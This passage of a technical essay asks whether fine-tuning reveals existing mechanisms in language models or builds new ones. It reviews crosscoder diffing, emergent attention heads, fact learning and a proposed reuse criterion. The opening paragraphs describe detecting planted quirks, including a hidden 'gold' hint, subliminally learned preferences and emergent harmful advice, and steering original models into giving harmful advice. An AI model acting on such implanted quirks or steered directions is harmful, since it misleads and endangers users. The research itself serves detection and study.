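The researchers tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten models with known quirks. Some had learned a false fact, one hinted at the word "gold" without revealing it, one expressed a preference for cats after training on number sequences, and several gave harmful advice on many subjects after training on bad advice about one subject. A method succeeded if it found a latent whose most activating texts made sense and whose direction changed the relevant behaviour when added or subtracted. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models. A plain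 BatchTopK crosscoder succeeded on four or five, depending on the budget and on which of the paper's two counts is right. A version with designated shared latents, which *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) also uses, succeeded on six. If BatchTopK can miss half of these planted changes, its counts of zero for medical training and RL are weak evidence that nothing changed.

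A method built to find differences might report ones that don't exist, so Kassem and colleagues tested it on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. All the non-shared latents had nearly equal decoder lengths in the two copies, with one copy's share of the total between 0.492 and 0.506. This is a good control for false differences, but it cannot show whether the method mistakes a strengthened feature for a new one, because no feature differed in strength between the copies.

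The researchers also added the directions to the original models, before the narrow fine-tuning. One original model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but agreed with the claim once they added the relevant direction. They also made original models give harmful advice this way. The cat direction had a less specific effect, making the model express fondness for animals in general. The later layers of the original models could therefore already act on most of these directions, even though the decoder lengths had indicated that they were specific to the fine-tuned models. But the original models had already been through instruction tuning, so this ability need not have come from pretraining. The test also doesn't show that an original model would ever produce such a direction by itself.

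### Checking a claim that a feature is new

Comparisons of this kind can make old features look new, as the L1 crosscoder did, or miss real changes, as BatchTopK did with narrow fine-tuning. If the shop's engineer finds a fine-tuned-only latent for the next weekday, she should first run the same method on two identical copies of the base model to check whether it reports differences that don't exist. She should also run it on a copy in which she has planted a change of about the same size, to check whether it misses real ones. She also needs this second test if she finds no such latent and wants to claim that fine-tuning added nothing.

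Next, she should apply latent scaling and look for the same direction in the base model on other kinds of text. If the direction appears there, fine-tuning changed when the model uses the feature. She should also give the base model's next-day block the input that block receives in the fine-tuned model. If it already weakly outputs "Wednesday", fine-tuning strengthened an existing step.

Finally, she should remove the latent from the fine-tuned model to see whether the model stops naming the right day, and add it to the base model to see whether that model starts naming it. If the base model does, then, as with patching between models, this would mean that only the part that produces the feature can be new.

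## New attention heads and newly stored facts

Fine-tuning could give an existing attention head a new function. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, say this happens on a large scale in reasoning models. They report that SFT and distillation steadily add specialized "reasoning heads", while RL tries out a few heads at a time and keeps those that improve the reward. If they are right, this is the most direct evidence so far that fine-tuning builds new mechanisms. It could also help explain why steering recovered only about 11% of the gap for distilled reasoning models.

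### What makes a head "emergent"

Park and colleagues traced one circuit in a baseline model and another in the trained model. They used EAP-IG to keep the 5,000 highest-scoring edges, then dropped the weaker ones. A head counts as emergent if it appears in the trained model's circuit but not in the baseline's. The main baseline, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, had 56 heads in its circuit for problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition.

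| Training | Emergent heads |
|---|---|
| Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | 32 |
| SFT on worked mathematics solutions | 34 |
| RL on the same mathematics problems | 19 |
| RL on grade-school problems | 20 |

About two thirds of the baseline's attention heads and all of its MLP blocks stayed in the circuit after distillation. In the SFT run, with circuits traced every 100 steps, about half of the emergent heads had appeared by step 100, and most remained until the end. Under RL, the number of newly active heads rose and fell with the reward, and many heads that appeared early later dropped out.

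The contrast between SFT and RL is less certain than it looks. The main RL run used a learning rate forty times lower than the SFT run's, so we would expect it to change the model less. The researchers also plot an RL run at half the SFT rate, but they don't discuss whether the heads behaved differently. When they repeated the experiment on a small Llama model, RL brought in many more heads after step 500, much as SFT did.

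A bigger problem is that the researchers used different text to find the baseline and trained circuits. For the baseline, the clean prompt was a problem followed by the opening of an ordinary answer, such as "We'll use Python to help us". The corrupted prompt used the opening of a reasoning model's answer, such as "Okay, so I have this problem". For the trained model, they swapped the two. A head that responds to informal, hesitant text could therefore enter the trained model's circuit even if training hadn't changed it. Such a head would appear at the first checkpoint, as about half of the SFT heads did.

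Another of their experiments shows how much the text affects which heads appear in a circuit. Qwen3-8B has a setting that turns its written reasoning on or off by changing the prompt. With reasoning off, the circuit contained many heads that were absent with it on, although the weights were the same. By the definition above, those heads would count as "emerging" when a user turned reasoning off. A simple control would be to trace the baseline's circuit on the trained model's text as well and exclude any heads found there.

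According to the paper, the baselines are also instruction-tuned, so a head missing from a baseline's circuit might have been in the base model's circuit before instruction tuning.

### Why a head new to the list may be an old one

Even with identical prompts, a newly listed head may not be new, because the list depends on a cutoff. If the shop's engineer lists every head that scores at least 0.10, a second carrier head that scores 0.09 before fine-tuning and 0.11 afterwards joins the list although it has hardly changed. A head's score can also rise with no change to its own weights. Earlier layers may now give it a clearer representation of the weekday, or the head that used to contribute most may now contribute less.

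Chhabra and colleagues found that some of the components that joined GPT-2's circuit for indirect objects simply repeated what existing components did. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) instead concludes that, for the same task in Mistral-7B, full supervised fine-tuning adds mechanisms that are "fundamentally absent" from the current parameters. It uses a brief training run on 1% of the data to estimate the circuit after full fine-tuning, and the estimated circuit has more intermediate nodes than the current one. But the higher count does not show that the mechanisms are new, because components that duplicate existing ones, as in GPT-2, would also raise it.

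Which heads appear important also depends on how researchers score them. *Ghost Heads Across Training* compared two forms of activation patching throughout the training of OLMo-3-7B, one based on the model's single most likely output and the other on its whole output distribution. Some heads, which the paper calls "ghost heads", had a large effect by the first measure and almost none by the second. They peaked whenever the training objective changed, then faded. Park and colleagues scored edges by their effect on the distribution, so their lists should avoid ghost heads. However, *Ghost Heads Across Training* also found that RL shifted the whole model slightly instead of reorganizing individual circuits, which fits poorly with the idea that RL tests heads and discards the useless ones.

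### Removing the emergent heads

If the emergent heads produce the new reasoning ability, removing them should reduce the trained model's performance more than removing other heads does. Park and colleagues tested this in two of DeepSeek's distilled models by setting the outputs of 5 to 10 heads to zero. For comparison, they also removed heads found only in the baseline's circuit and heads from a circuit for trivia questions.

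Their AIME scores all match a whole number of correct answers out of 30, and their scores on AMC, an easier competition, all match a whole number out of 83. This suggests that each score in this comparison comes from one answer per problem, although the paper describes averaging over several. The table gives the number of problems solved.

| Model | Heads removed | AIME 2024 (of 30) | AIME 2025 (of 30) | AMC (of 83) |
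|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 9 | 8 | 55 |
| 1.5B | Emergent reasoning heads | 8 | 5 | 49 |
| 1.5B | Baseline-only heads | 9 | 7 | 44 |
| 1.5B | Trivia heads | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7B | None | 12 | 13 | 68 |
| 7B | Emergent reasoning heads | 16 | 14 | 65 |
| 7B | Baseline-only heads | 16 | 13 | 69 |
| 7B | Trivia heads | 15 | 15 | 66 |

The paper's example of a loss is the smaller model's drop on AIME 2024 from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem. Across all three tests, this model solved 72 problems with all its heads, 62 without the reasoning heads and 60 without the baseline-only heads. The supposedly new reasoning heads therefore mattered no more than the baseline-only heads, which had dropped out of the circuit.

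In the 7B model, removing the reasoning heads raised the AIME 2024 score from 40.0% to 53.3%. Removing either of the other sets raised it by about as much. All three sets may have been harmful, but the intact model more likely had an unlucky run, since it samples its answers at random and the test has only 30 problems. Either way, these results are no evidence that the 7B model's reasoning depends on its emergent heads.

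The SFT experiment does not show that the new heads were specialized for reasoning. When the researchers removed about ten of the heads that had emerged during SFT, accuracy on AIME, AMC and a third mathematics test fell almost to zero, a drop far too large to be noise. But removing the trivia heads also reduced the 1.5B distilled model's accuracy to zero.

Setting a head's output to zero is also harsher than replacing it with an average. Later layers have adapted to the part of the output that stays the same on every text, and losing that part can disable the model even if the head contributes nothing to reasoning. In a pilot test on the 1.5B distilled model, replacing the outputs of five reasoning heads with averages lowered AMC accuracy from about 60% to about 50%, and so did replacing those of five baseline heads. Park and colleagues chose zeroing partly because averaging barely separated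 the two groups, and they say their results show only what happens under complete removal.

It is also unclear which model collapsed. The paper's text describes the collapse as consistent across checkpoints, but the results table lists it under the baseline model, next to that model's own scores of 13.3%, 38.5% and 56.0%. If the researchers removed the heads from the baseline, the model already depended on them before SFT, so they cannot be new. If the researchers removed the heads from the SFT checkpoints, we would still need to know how removing them affects the baseline.

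In the baseline model, the researchers also scaled the output of the heads that emerged early in RL on grade-school problems. Multiplying it by 1.3 raised accuracy on the third test, MATH, from 56% to 60%, and halving it raised accuracy to 63%. Both changes reduced the number of AIME 2024 problems solved from four to one. Park and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between benchmarks. But if these heads helped with AIME and hurt MATH, strengthening and weakening them should have had opposite effects.

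### Facts that pretraining cannot have stored

It is easier to show that a fact is new than that an attention head is. If a fact appears nowhere in the pretraining data and the model could not have inferred it, any stored record of it must come from later training. The model may still retrieve the fact using circuits it already had.

Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, invented people and gave each a birth date, city, major, university and employer. They trained GPT-2 and other models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on texts about these people, using the next-token objective of pretraining. Throughout training, they used EAP-IG to trace the circuit for recalling the new facts.

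The circuit developed in two phases. To follow them, the researchers measured how widely importance was spread across its edges:

H = −Σ P(e) log P(e)

Here P(e) is edge e's share of the total score. If four edges have equal shares, H is log 4, or about 1.39. If one edge has 97% and the other three have 1% each, H is about 0.17. In the first phase, H fell quickly as a few edges became dominant. In the second phase, H fell slowly and the circuit's structure changed little, while recall kept improving.

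Mover heads bring information about the subject to the position where the model answers. During the first phase, their share of the circuit rose from almost zero to a stable level, and they appeared mainly in the middle and later layers. Ou and colleagues conclude that the model first develops a way to extract the facts, then stores richer information about each person in the lower layers.

Training appears to have built new mover heads, but GPT-2 could already recall many real facts, so it probably had mover heads for those. Before training, these heads would have had no facts about invented people to retrieve, so they would not have shown up in the circuit for invented people. Their share of the circuit would therefore rise from near zero even if training only added facts for existing heads to retrieve. Checking whether the same heads moved facts about real people before training would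 help decide between these explanations.

Ou and colleagues took circuits from earlier and later in GPT-2 small's training and ran their structures at each stage of training. By the end, the structures from after the phase change performed 54% better than those from before it. The early structures improved too, so even a circuit chosen before the model had learned the facts could recall some of them later. Each circuit contained about 8,000 of the model's 32,491 edges, which makes this less surprising. Models also learned new facts faster when they already stored some information about the subject, which suggests that training builds on existing representations where possible.

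### Knowing a fact and using it

A model can store a fact in a form that is hard to use, so fine-tuning may fail to bring it out. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) pretrained models on short biographies until they predicted the first token of each fact with over 99% accuracy. Fine-tuning then taught them to answer questions about half of the people, but they could answer almost none about the other half, whose facts they had also memorized. The models did better when the pretraining texts presented each person in varied ways.

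Newly taught facts can have a similar problem. Suppose the shop trains its model on the fact that a courier called Zephyr delivers in one day. The model can recall Zephyr's delivery time and work out the day after Tuesday. But when a customer asks when a Tuesday order with Zephyr will arrive, the model gets the answer wrong.

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, studied this gap by training six Qwen and Llama models on facts from biomedical and academic databases. The models initially knew at most 6% of these facts. A model might learn that the protein IGFBP3 is expressed in embryos and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3, and then be asked which drug targets the proteins expressed in embryos. After training, the models recalled at least 97% of the single facts but answered only 5% to 18% of these two-step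 questions.

To find out why, the researchers used self-patching. They ran the two-step question, copied the residual stream at the word "embryo" from one layer, and inserted it at the same word in another layer of the same model, trying every pair of layers. The patch adds no outside information, because the model has already computed everything in it.

The researchers followed two facts through training and found that patching hardly helped until the model had memorized the fact. After that, some patches produced the correct answer even though the model still failed without them. Over time, patches between more pairs of layers worked. For one fact, the working patches eventually included the model's normal arrangement, in which each layer keeps its own output, and the model began to answer without help. This didn't happen for the other fact. The researchers think this is because training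 nearly stops changing the model once it can recall a fact, even if the fact hasn't reached the layers that combine it with others.

| Two-step questions answered, biomedical facts | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 7.8% | 11.4% | 12.4% |
| Patch from an unrelated fact | 15.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% |
| Model writes out its reasoning | 13.2% | 28.8% | 39.0% |
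| Best self-patch | 44.0% | 54.2% | 50.4% |

The last row is an upper limit because it uses the most effective layers. Inserting an unrelated representation also helped a little, so part of the gain comes from disturbing the model. For the 7B model, writing out the reasoning recovered most of what self-patching did, which suggests the fact was usually available if the model could take one step at a time.

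Copying a late layer's output into a middle layer also gives the model a second pass through the layers in between. Some of the improvement might come from this extra computation rather than from moving the fact to the right place. Extra computation cannot explain all of it, because patches from early layers into middle ones also worked, even though they skip layers.

A training method that Dai and colleagues developed provides better evidence, because it needs no patch when the model answers. While the model learns single facts, an added term pulls its middle-layer representation of the subject towards the later one:

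loss = ordinary loss + λ · ‖h(middle) − h(late)‖² / ‖h(late)‖²

The later representation serves as a fixed target. With λ set to 1, accuracy on two-step questions nearly doubled in two Qwen models and rose by about a fifth in two Llama models, without harming recall. Applying the same term to other words, or between two late layers, helped little or not at all.

Neither this method nor ordinary fine-tuning used any two-step questions, so the models must have already had some ability to combine facts, although the facts themselves were new. When such a model answers correctly about mecasermin, it applies that existing ability to facts it learned during fine-tuning.

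How the model represents older facts also matters to how new ones generalize. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) tests, for example, whether a model that has learned to link Paris with "crab" also links Munich with it. How well a linear readout could find a known fact before fine-tuning was a better predictor of this generalization than whether the model could recall the fact. Two base models that recall the same facts equally well may therefore learn different things from the same fine-tuning.

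### Teaching a new procedure

Nobody doubts that training can store a new fact, so facts are a fairly easy test of whether fine-tuning can build new circuits. A procedure that the base model lacked would be a better test. The closest example I have found is in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), where Li, Guo and Andreas trained or fine-tuned transformers to follow a set of objects through a series of rearrangements and give the order after each one.

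The models learned one of two methods. The first combines neighbouring rearrangements, then combines the results, so that the span doubles with each layer:

h(t, l) = the combined effect of the last 2ˡ rearrangements up to step t

With eight rearrangements, the first layer combines them into pairs, the second combines the pairs into groups of four, and the third produces the final order. In the second method, the model first works out whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders. It then finds the final order in a way similar to the first method. Li and colleagues identified the methods partly by patching in the early part of a sequence at different layers. In the first method, the length of the part needed to change the answer grows exponentially with depth. Li and colleagues found no sign that the models worked through the rearrangements one at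 a time.

This account describes in detail how a trained model carries out a procedure, but it doesn't show which parts existed before fine-tuning. Fine-tuned models resemble models trained from scratch, but that doesn't settle the question either, because both might arrive at a method that suits the transformer architecture. Models learned one of two methods, and which one they learned varied a good deal by chance. If it also varies across fine-tuning runs that start from the same pretrained model, then pretraining probably didn't produce a single finished method, though it may have supplied some of the parts.

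I have found no controlled study in which researchers taught a model a procedure absent from its pretraining data, worked out the resulting mechanism, and then looked for each part of it in the base model. Jain and colleagues had suitable models, because they controlled what their transformers learned in pretraining and some of them learned to count b's during fine-tuning. But they investigated what happened to the old ability to count a's and did not trace how the models counted b's.

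## A mechanistic criterion for revealing, stated and tested

Most of the cases so far mix old and new machinery. In the experiments by Dai and colleagues, for instance, the models learned new facts but combined them using an ability they already had. To decide whether fine-tuning revealed a capability in such a mixture, we have to say which part must be old and what it must still do after training. A reasonable attempt is to say that fine-tuning revealed a capability if these conditions hold:

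1. Presence: a mechanism in the base model already computes what the task needs.
2. Continuity: the same mechanism does the causal work in the fine-tuned model.
3. Dependence: what fine-tuning added could not do the task without that mechanism.

Suppose the next-day block in the shop's base model already turns Tuesday into Wednesday. Presence holds, but fine-tuning might have built a separate table of answers for order notes instead of using the block. Continuity rules out that case, and dependence rules out a less obvious one, in which the old block and a new table both produce "Wednesday" and the table alone would have been enough.

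### Testing the conditions

To test whether the block is already present in the base model, the engineer needs inputs on which that model succeeds, such as "Today is Tuesday, so tomorrow is". She traces the circuit on those inputs and checks that the block gives the right day for all seven weekdays while the rest of the model runs as usual. If she finds no such input, she can patch the carrier head's output from the fine-tuned model into the base model and read what the base model's block adds to the residual stream.

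To test continuity, she patches the block's output from a Friday note into a Tuesday note in the fine-tuned model. If the answer changes to Saturday, the block causally affects the answer. But fine-tuning might have rewritten the block, so she also restores its base-model weights and leaves the rest of the model fine-tuned, as Gupta and colleagues did with six attention heads. The model should still name the right day.

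To test whether the fine-tuned model depends on the block, she ablates the block in that model. If accuracy falls from 90% to about 14%, the rate for guessing among seven days, the additions cannot do the task alone. If accuracy stays near 85%, the additions probably can do it alone, unless another old part took over. She can check for that by restoring the base weights in whatever part replaced the block. For comparison, she should also ablate an equally large block that some other task uses.

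### Lewis on dispositions

Philosophers have faced a similar problem in defining dispositions such as fragility. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, credits the philosopher C. B. Martin with refuting definitions of the kind that call a glass fragile if it would break when struck. Martin imagined a dead wire connected to a machine that makes the wire live the instant a conductor touches it. A current would flow if we touched the wire, but the wire is not live. Its lack of the disposition is "finkish", meaning that testing for the disposition would end the lack.

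Fine-tuning is much like Martin's machine because it supplies the ability we wanted to test for. Nearly any network would therefore succeed if we trained it for long enough. The trivialization objection depends on a conditional of this kind.

Lewis keeps the conditional but requires the object to have a causal basis for the response beforehand. On his analysis, x is disposed at time t to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x has some intrinsic property B at t, and there is a later time t′, such that:

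if s happened to x at t, and x kept B until t′, then s and x's having B would together be an x-complete cause of x giving r.

An intrinsic property belongs to the object itself, not to its surroundings. An x-complete cause includes everything intrinsic to x that the response needs, though it may leave out things in the environment. *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* gives a simpler version: the object has an intrinsic property because of which it would respond if it kept that property. This version is easier to remember, but it drops the word "complete", which matters a good deal for fine-tuning.

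Lewis added completeness to deal with a glass that needs both properties B and B′ to break but has only B. Striking the glass would instantly supply B′. B would then help cause the breaking, yet the unstruck glass does not seem fragile. Similarly, suppose the shop's base model has the carrier head but no next-day block, and fine-tuning supplies the block. The old carrier head helps produce "Wednesday", but the base model could not work out the next day.

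In another of Lewis's cases, a glass is fragile because of one property, but a blow would replace that property with a different one that also makes it fragile. The glass would then break because of the new property. The shop's model might likewise lose its next-day block during training and gain a lookup table. In that case, the base model had the capability, but fine-tuning replaced it instead of revealing it.

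The basis has to be intrinsic because a disposition can depend on something external. Lewis's Willie, for example, is a weakling who is dangerous to mess with only because he has a very big brother. The base model in Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid similarly relied on a complete reasoning model to choose each kind of step.

The criterion is more lenient than Lewis's analysis in one respect. Under Lewis's analysis, the base model has no disposition to answer an order note correctly, because something inside the model has to change first. The criterion requires a complete basis only for the computation, so training may still supply a trigger or a way of getting the result into the output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "canonical dispositions" for those that spell out both stimulus and response. In these terms, the base model may be disposed to write "Wednesday" when its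 block receives "Tuesday", but not when it reads an order note. A randomly initialized network has neither disposition, although it is disposed to acquire both if we train it for long enough.

Busck Gundersen (2017) argues that no available defence saves Lewis's analysis of dispositions from the problem of masks. A mask prevents a response even though the disposition and the stimulus are both present, as an antidote does with a poison. Models contain masks too, such as heads that push the output towards a price or a street name. The test for presence avoids this problem because it measures the result at the block, before other components can outweigh it.

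### Harding and Sharadin on trying

Harding and Sharadin also start from a conditional, the old idea that a person can do something if she would do it if she tried. A language model does not obviously try to do anything, so they substitute a condition about explanation. For a given way of testing a task φ, a model M is able to do φ if and only if, under some set of background conditions, the following holds reliably across the test questions:

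if the best explanation of M's output is that it is directed at φ, then M succeeds at φ.

One suggested check on the explanation is to vary the input. The output should change when the question changes in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same otherwise. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The correct answer is not evidence that the model added the numbers, because it would also answer 57 if the question were 24 + 34.

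We need this check before we apply the mechanistic criterion. On strings where the numbers of a's and b's still differ by one, the shortcut model of Jain and colleagues satisfies all three conditions, because it gets its answer by adding one to the old count of a's. That result is correct, but it would be a mistake to report it as a revealed ability to count b's. Changing only the number of b's would expose the mistake.

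Harding and Sharadin think that RL from human feedback usually changes how often a model tries to do something without changing whether it succeeds when it tries. A model trained not to write hate speech therefore keeps the ability to write it. They see a difficulty if training works so well that no prompt gets the model to try. We would then want to say that the model had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. One amendment they consider is to require some action that would count as success and that the model has a reasonable probability of performing.

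The same difficulty arises for a base model whose circuit no prompt can activate. Harding and Sharadin concede that behaviour alone cannot distinguish two capabilities that always produce the same outputs, and that a researcher may have to look inside the model. The criterion also differs from their account of what one model can do, because it concerns how a second model came to do it.

| What the shop's base model had | Was it able to name the next day, on Harding and Sharadin's account? | Did fine-tuning reveal the capability, on the mechanistic criterion? |
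|---|---|---|
| A next-day circuit that some prompt activates, and that fine-tuning kept | Yes | Yes |
| A next-day circuit that no prompt activates, and that fine-tuning kept | Unclear | Yes |
| A next-day circuit that fine-tuning replaced with a table | Yes, if some prompt activated it | No |
| A carrier head but no next-day block | No | No |

### Limiting what the addition may do

In Jain and colleagues' formula g∘f, the old computation f hardly matters if the added g can be any function. If f simply copies the order note without losing information, g can do the whole task, so every task has the form g∘f. Even then, g depends on f in a sense, because it needs the note as input.

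Lewis faced a version of this problem, because B might be an irrelevant property such as the colour of the glass, or an artificial one such as being either unstruck or breaking. He excluded these by requiring B to cause the response. That requirement doesn't exclude a copy of the note, because the copy helps to cause the answer.

A better fix is to compare g with what an addition would need to do the task from the input alone. Suppose each of the shop's notes gives one of 365 order dates and a delivery time of 1 to 60 days. If the base model already works out the arrival date as a number, g only has to turn 365 numbers into names. If the base model only copies the note, g would need 365 × 60 = 21,900 entries as a lookup table, and any smaller g would have to do the date arithmetic itself.

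A researcher can test this by training a fixed-size addition to the intact base model and another of the same size to a copy with f ablated, then testing both on combinations of date and delivery time absent from training. If only the addition to the intact model succeeds, f contributed substantially to that success. The steering vector that made base Llama follow hints meets a similar standard, because the same vector was used for every question.

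The original weekday task does badly on this test. Mapping day numbers to names takes seven entries, and so does mapping each day to the next, such as Tuesday to Wednesday, so reusing the old block makes what fine-tuning has to add almost no smaller. For a step that small, there may be no useful difference between revealing and conferring.

### Mechanisms in random networks

Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, left the weights of a large image-recognition network at their random starting values and trained only the choice of which connections to keep. The remaining network classified photographs about as well as an ordinary trained network. If any subset of a network can count as a mechanism, random networks already contain mechanisms for difficult tasks, so a mechanism's presence before fine-tuning is far too weak a criterion for saying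 that fine-tuning revealed it.

In that experiment, the learning happens through selection. Choosing 8,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections can convey up to about 26,000 bits of information about a task, while choosing five of Llama-7B's 1,024 attention heads conveys at most about 43. A researcher who searches through enough subsets will find a good one for reasons that have little to do with pretraining. Méloux and colleagues, for example, counted 85 perfect circuits in one tiny network.

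We can fix the criterion by requiring the mechanism to work inside the intact base model. The subnetwork in a random network works only after the connections around it are removed, because they scramble its intermediate results. A masked next-day block, by contrast, receives "Tuesday" and writes "Wednesday" even while other components push the output towards a price. By this standard, Llama's improvement on the boxes task after researchers ablated most of its heads is only weak evidence that the mechanism was present in the base model.

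A good control is to run the same search on a randomly initialized network of the same size. If the search also finds an adequate circuit there, it is too powerful for its results to be evidence about pretraining.

### The old output plus a difference

*TuCo* relies on the fact that we can write any fine-tuned layer as the base model's layer plus a correction:

x(next) = x + F_base(x) + [F_tuned(x) − F_base(x)]

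Here x is the residual stream that reaches the layer in the fine-tuned model, and F is what a layer adds to it. The equation is exact and assumes nothing about circuits. It would hold even if the fine-tuned weights came from an unrelated model of the same shape. We can therefore always describe a fine-tuned model as the original model's computation plus something new, but this description is not evidence that the original computation does anything.

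Suppose the next-day block adds 5 units towards "Wednesday" in the base model, and training erases that contribution. The equation then gives 5 + (−5), as if the old mechanism were still there and a correction cancelled it exactly.

*TuCo* sums the base outputs and the corrections over all layers at the last token, and measures the size of one relative to both:

share = ‖sum of corrections‖ / (‖sum of base outputs‖ + ‖sum of corrections‖)

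This share, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how much fine-tuning changed the computation. It doesn't measure how new a capability is, because strengthening a mechanism and deleting it can give the same share. If the next-day block were the only part of the model, erasing it would give a share of 5/(5 + 5), or 0.5, and doubling its output would also give 0.5.

A small share does not prove revealing either. The researchers prove that if the corrections stay small relative to the base outputs at every layer, the final states of the two models stay close. But their bound includes the factor (1 + λ)ᴸ, where L is the number of layers and λ measures how sharply the base layers respond to changes in their input. With λ at 1 and 32 layers, the factor is over four billion, so in practice a small correction could still have large effects.

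The corrections influence behaviour. Multiplying them by 1.25 throughout Llama 2 13B raised its agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. To help apply the criterion, we can instead multiply the corrections by zero in only the layers that contain the supposed old mechanism, so that those layers run on the base model's weights. If the fine-tuned model still does the task, that gives some support to describing it as the old mechanism plus an addition.

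### Components, connections and algorithms

Whether the mechanism is the same can depend on how we describe it. After Chhabra and colleagues trained GPT-2 to give the wrong name, much the same heads did the opposite job. In CodeLlama, Tang and colleagues could exchange one set of heads for a mostly different set with little loss. If a mechanism is a list of components, GPT-2 kept its mechanism and CodeLlama has two. If it is an algorithm, GPT-2's mechanism changed and CodeLlama has only one. Describing a mechanism by its connections can give another answer, since a circuit may keep its components but change the connections between them.

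The best repair is probably to describe a mechanism as a series of steps and require the base model's own weights to carry out each step. For order notes, the steps are to bring over the order day, find the next day and output it. GPT-2's reversed heads fail this requirement because they no longer perform the same step. New heads that repeat an old algorithm also fail, because those heads did something else in the base model.

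In return, we give up a single verdict. If heads that used to carry prices now carry weekdays to an unchanged next-day block, fine-tuning built the carriers and revealed the next-day step. A single verdict would be misleading in such a case.

### New combinations of old mechanisms

A task may need two mechanisms that the base model has but never uses together, such as subtraction and multiplication for (61 − 45) × 45. Having both mechanisms in the base model isn't enough to show that fine-tuning revealed the combined ability. By that standard, training a random network would also reveal every MLP circuit it learned, because any such circuit is a combination of neurons that could already compute a weighted sum and pass on the result.

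Lewis's example of the glass without B′ suggests a better answer. The task needs the connection between the mechanisms, so that connection should count as a separate step with its own test. A researcher can check whether the base model already passes results between mechanisms in other tasks, as the models of Dai and colleagues could to some extent when they combined facts. If the base model uses the same connection elsewhere, the connection existed before fine-tuning. Otherwise, fine-tuning revealed the two skills but conferred the ability to combine them.

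The size of the existing parts also matters. Picking out one connection in GPT-2 small takes only about 15 bits, so joining two large existing circuits at a single point adds very little wiring. Building the multiplication step out of separate neurons would take far more bits, and it should not count as revealing a capability just because the neurons already existed.

### Finding the mechanism before fine-tuning

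The criterion would be more useful if we could apply it before fine-tuning. Some older evidence suggests this is partly possible. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small image generators on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for a small blue one, which the training data did not include. At first the models produced images closer to one of the familiar classes. But well before the ordinary request worked, the researchers could get a small blue circle by intervening on the models' internal representations.

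Park, Okawa and colleagues define a capability by what the model can produce, whatever method is used to elicit it, which is close to the presence condition. But they knew in advance which concepts to manipulate, and they used toy models. Also, the prompts began to work through more of the same training, whereas fine-tuning usually changes the data. They only hypothesize that generative models in general acquire hidden capabilities this way.

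*Beyond Static Interpretability* gives less reason to think the relevant parts can be found in advance. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned only 20% of Mistral-7B's parameters and compared several ways of choosing them. The table gives accuracy after training.

| How the researchers chose the parameters | True-or-false logic | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 88.3% | 43.8% |
| By their importance in the base model | 87.5% | 55.8% |
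| By their importance after a brief trial run | 92.8% | 87.2% |
| By a forecast based on the trial run | 98.5% | 98.8% |

Importance in the base model was no better than a random choice for logic, and only moderately better for arithmetic. The forecast did far better. It extrapolates from how each parameter's importance changes during the trial run, which uses a hundredth of the usual learning rate:

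E(tuned) ≈ E(base) + ½ · [S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)] · KΔθ

E is a parameter's estimated effect on the task, S is how quickly that effect changes as the weights θ change, Δθ is the change in the trial run, and K is how far to extrapolate. Even for the highest-ranked parts, the E(base) term was at least ten times smaller than the rest, so the forecast depends little on the base model's existing attributions. It also needs a trial run, so it isn't a prediction from the base model alone.

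These results do not show that the base model lacked the mechanisms. The scores indicate which parameters are useful to change, and a next-day block that already works does not need to change. The base model's attributions also came from the target task. On order notes, they would mostly identify the parts that produce prices and street names.

The researchers also found that tasks on which Mistral started near zero needed a larger K than tasks it could already partly do. They take starting accuracy to reflect how complete the old mechanism was. That is doubtful, because Mistral also started near zero on the logic task, where guessing between True and False would get half the answers right. A score that low suggests that Mistral was usually giving neither answer, which could happen even if its mechanism for logic was intact.

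A better search would start with prompts on which the base model succeeds, or with interventions like those on the image generators. Even a perfect search could establish only presence, because continuity and dependence concern what training does next. Training may not use an existing mechanism even if it would have worked. For example, a model that could already count b's used the shortcut instead.

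### A matter of degree

The repaired criterion gives the degree to which each step of the computation was already present in the base model, with a plain yes or no only at the extremes. No natural threshold separates a weak mechanism from an absent one. If the base model's next-day block writes "Wednesday" one-thirtieth as strongly as it does after fine-tuning, we could describe the change as strengthening an old step or as building most of a new one.

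One way to measure the degree is to combine the tests for continuity and dependence. For a given step, let A be the accuracy of the fine-tuned model under each intervention:

reuse = (A with base weights restored − A with the step ablated) / (A fine-tuned − A with the step ablated)

Suppose the fine-tuned model names the right day for 90% of notes. Accuracy falls to 15% when the engineer ablates the next-day block, and to 75% when she instead restores the block's base weights. Reuse is then (75 − 15)/(90 − 15), or 0.8. If the base model's block did nothing useful, restoring it would be no better than ablating it, and reuse would be 0.

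The score is unreliable if ablating the step hardly lowers accuracy, because the denominator is then close to zero and the model does not depend on the step. The score also understates how much of the old computation survived if the restored weights fit badly with neighbouring parts that changed during training. The engineer should identify the step on data not used to compute the score, because otherwise the search for a good subset will inflate it.

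When Gupta and colleagues restored six heads in Tulu, the model's rate of choosing the cued option hardly changed. Reuse would therefore be close to 1 for the weights they copied, provided that ablating the heads lowers the rate. A stored fact about an invented person would score close to 0, while the heads that retrieve it could still score high. Averaging those two scores would give about 0.5, which would be inaccurate for both the fact and the heads.

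## Whether the criterion can replace cutoffs on data or compute

The shop's engineer needs a traced circuit, the weights of both models and several rounds of intervention to compute a reuse score, but she can apply a cutoff just by looking up how many order notes she trained on. The mechanistic criterion is worth the extra work only if it gives considerably better answers.

### For and against cutoffs

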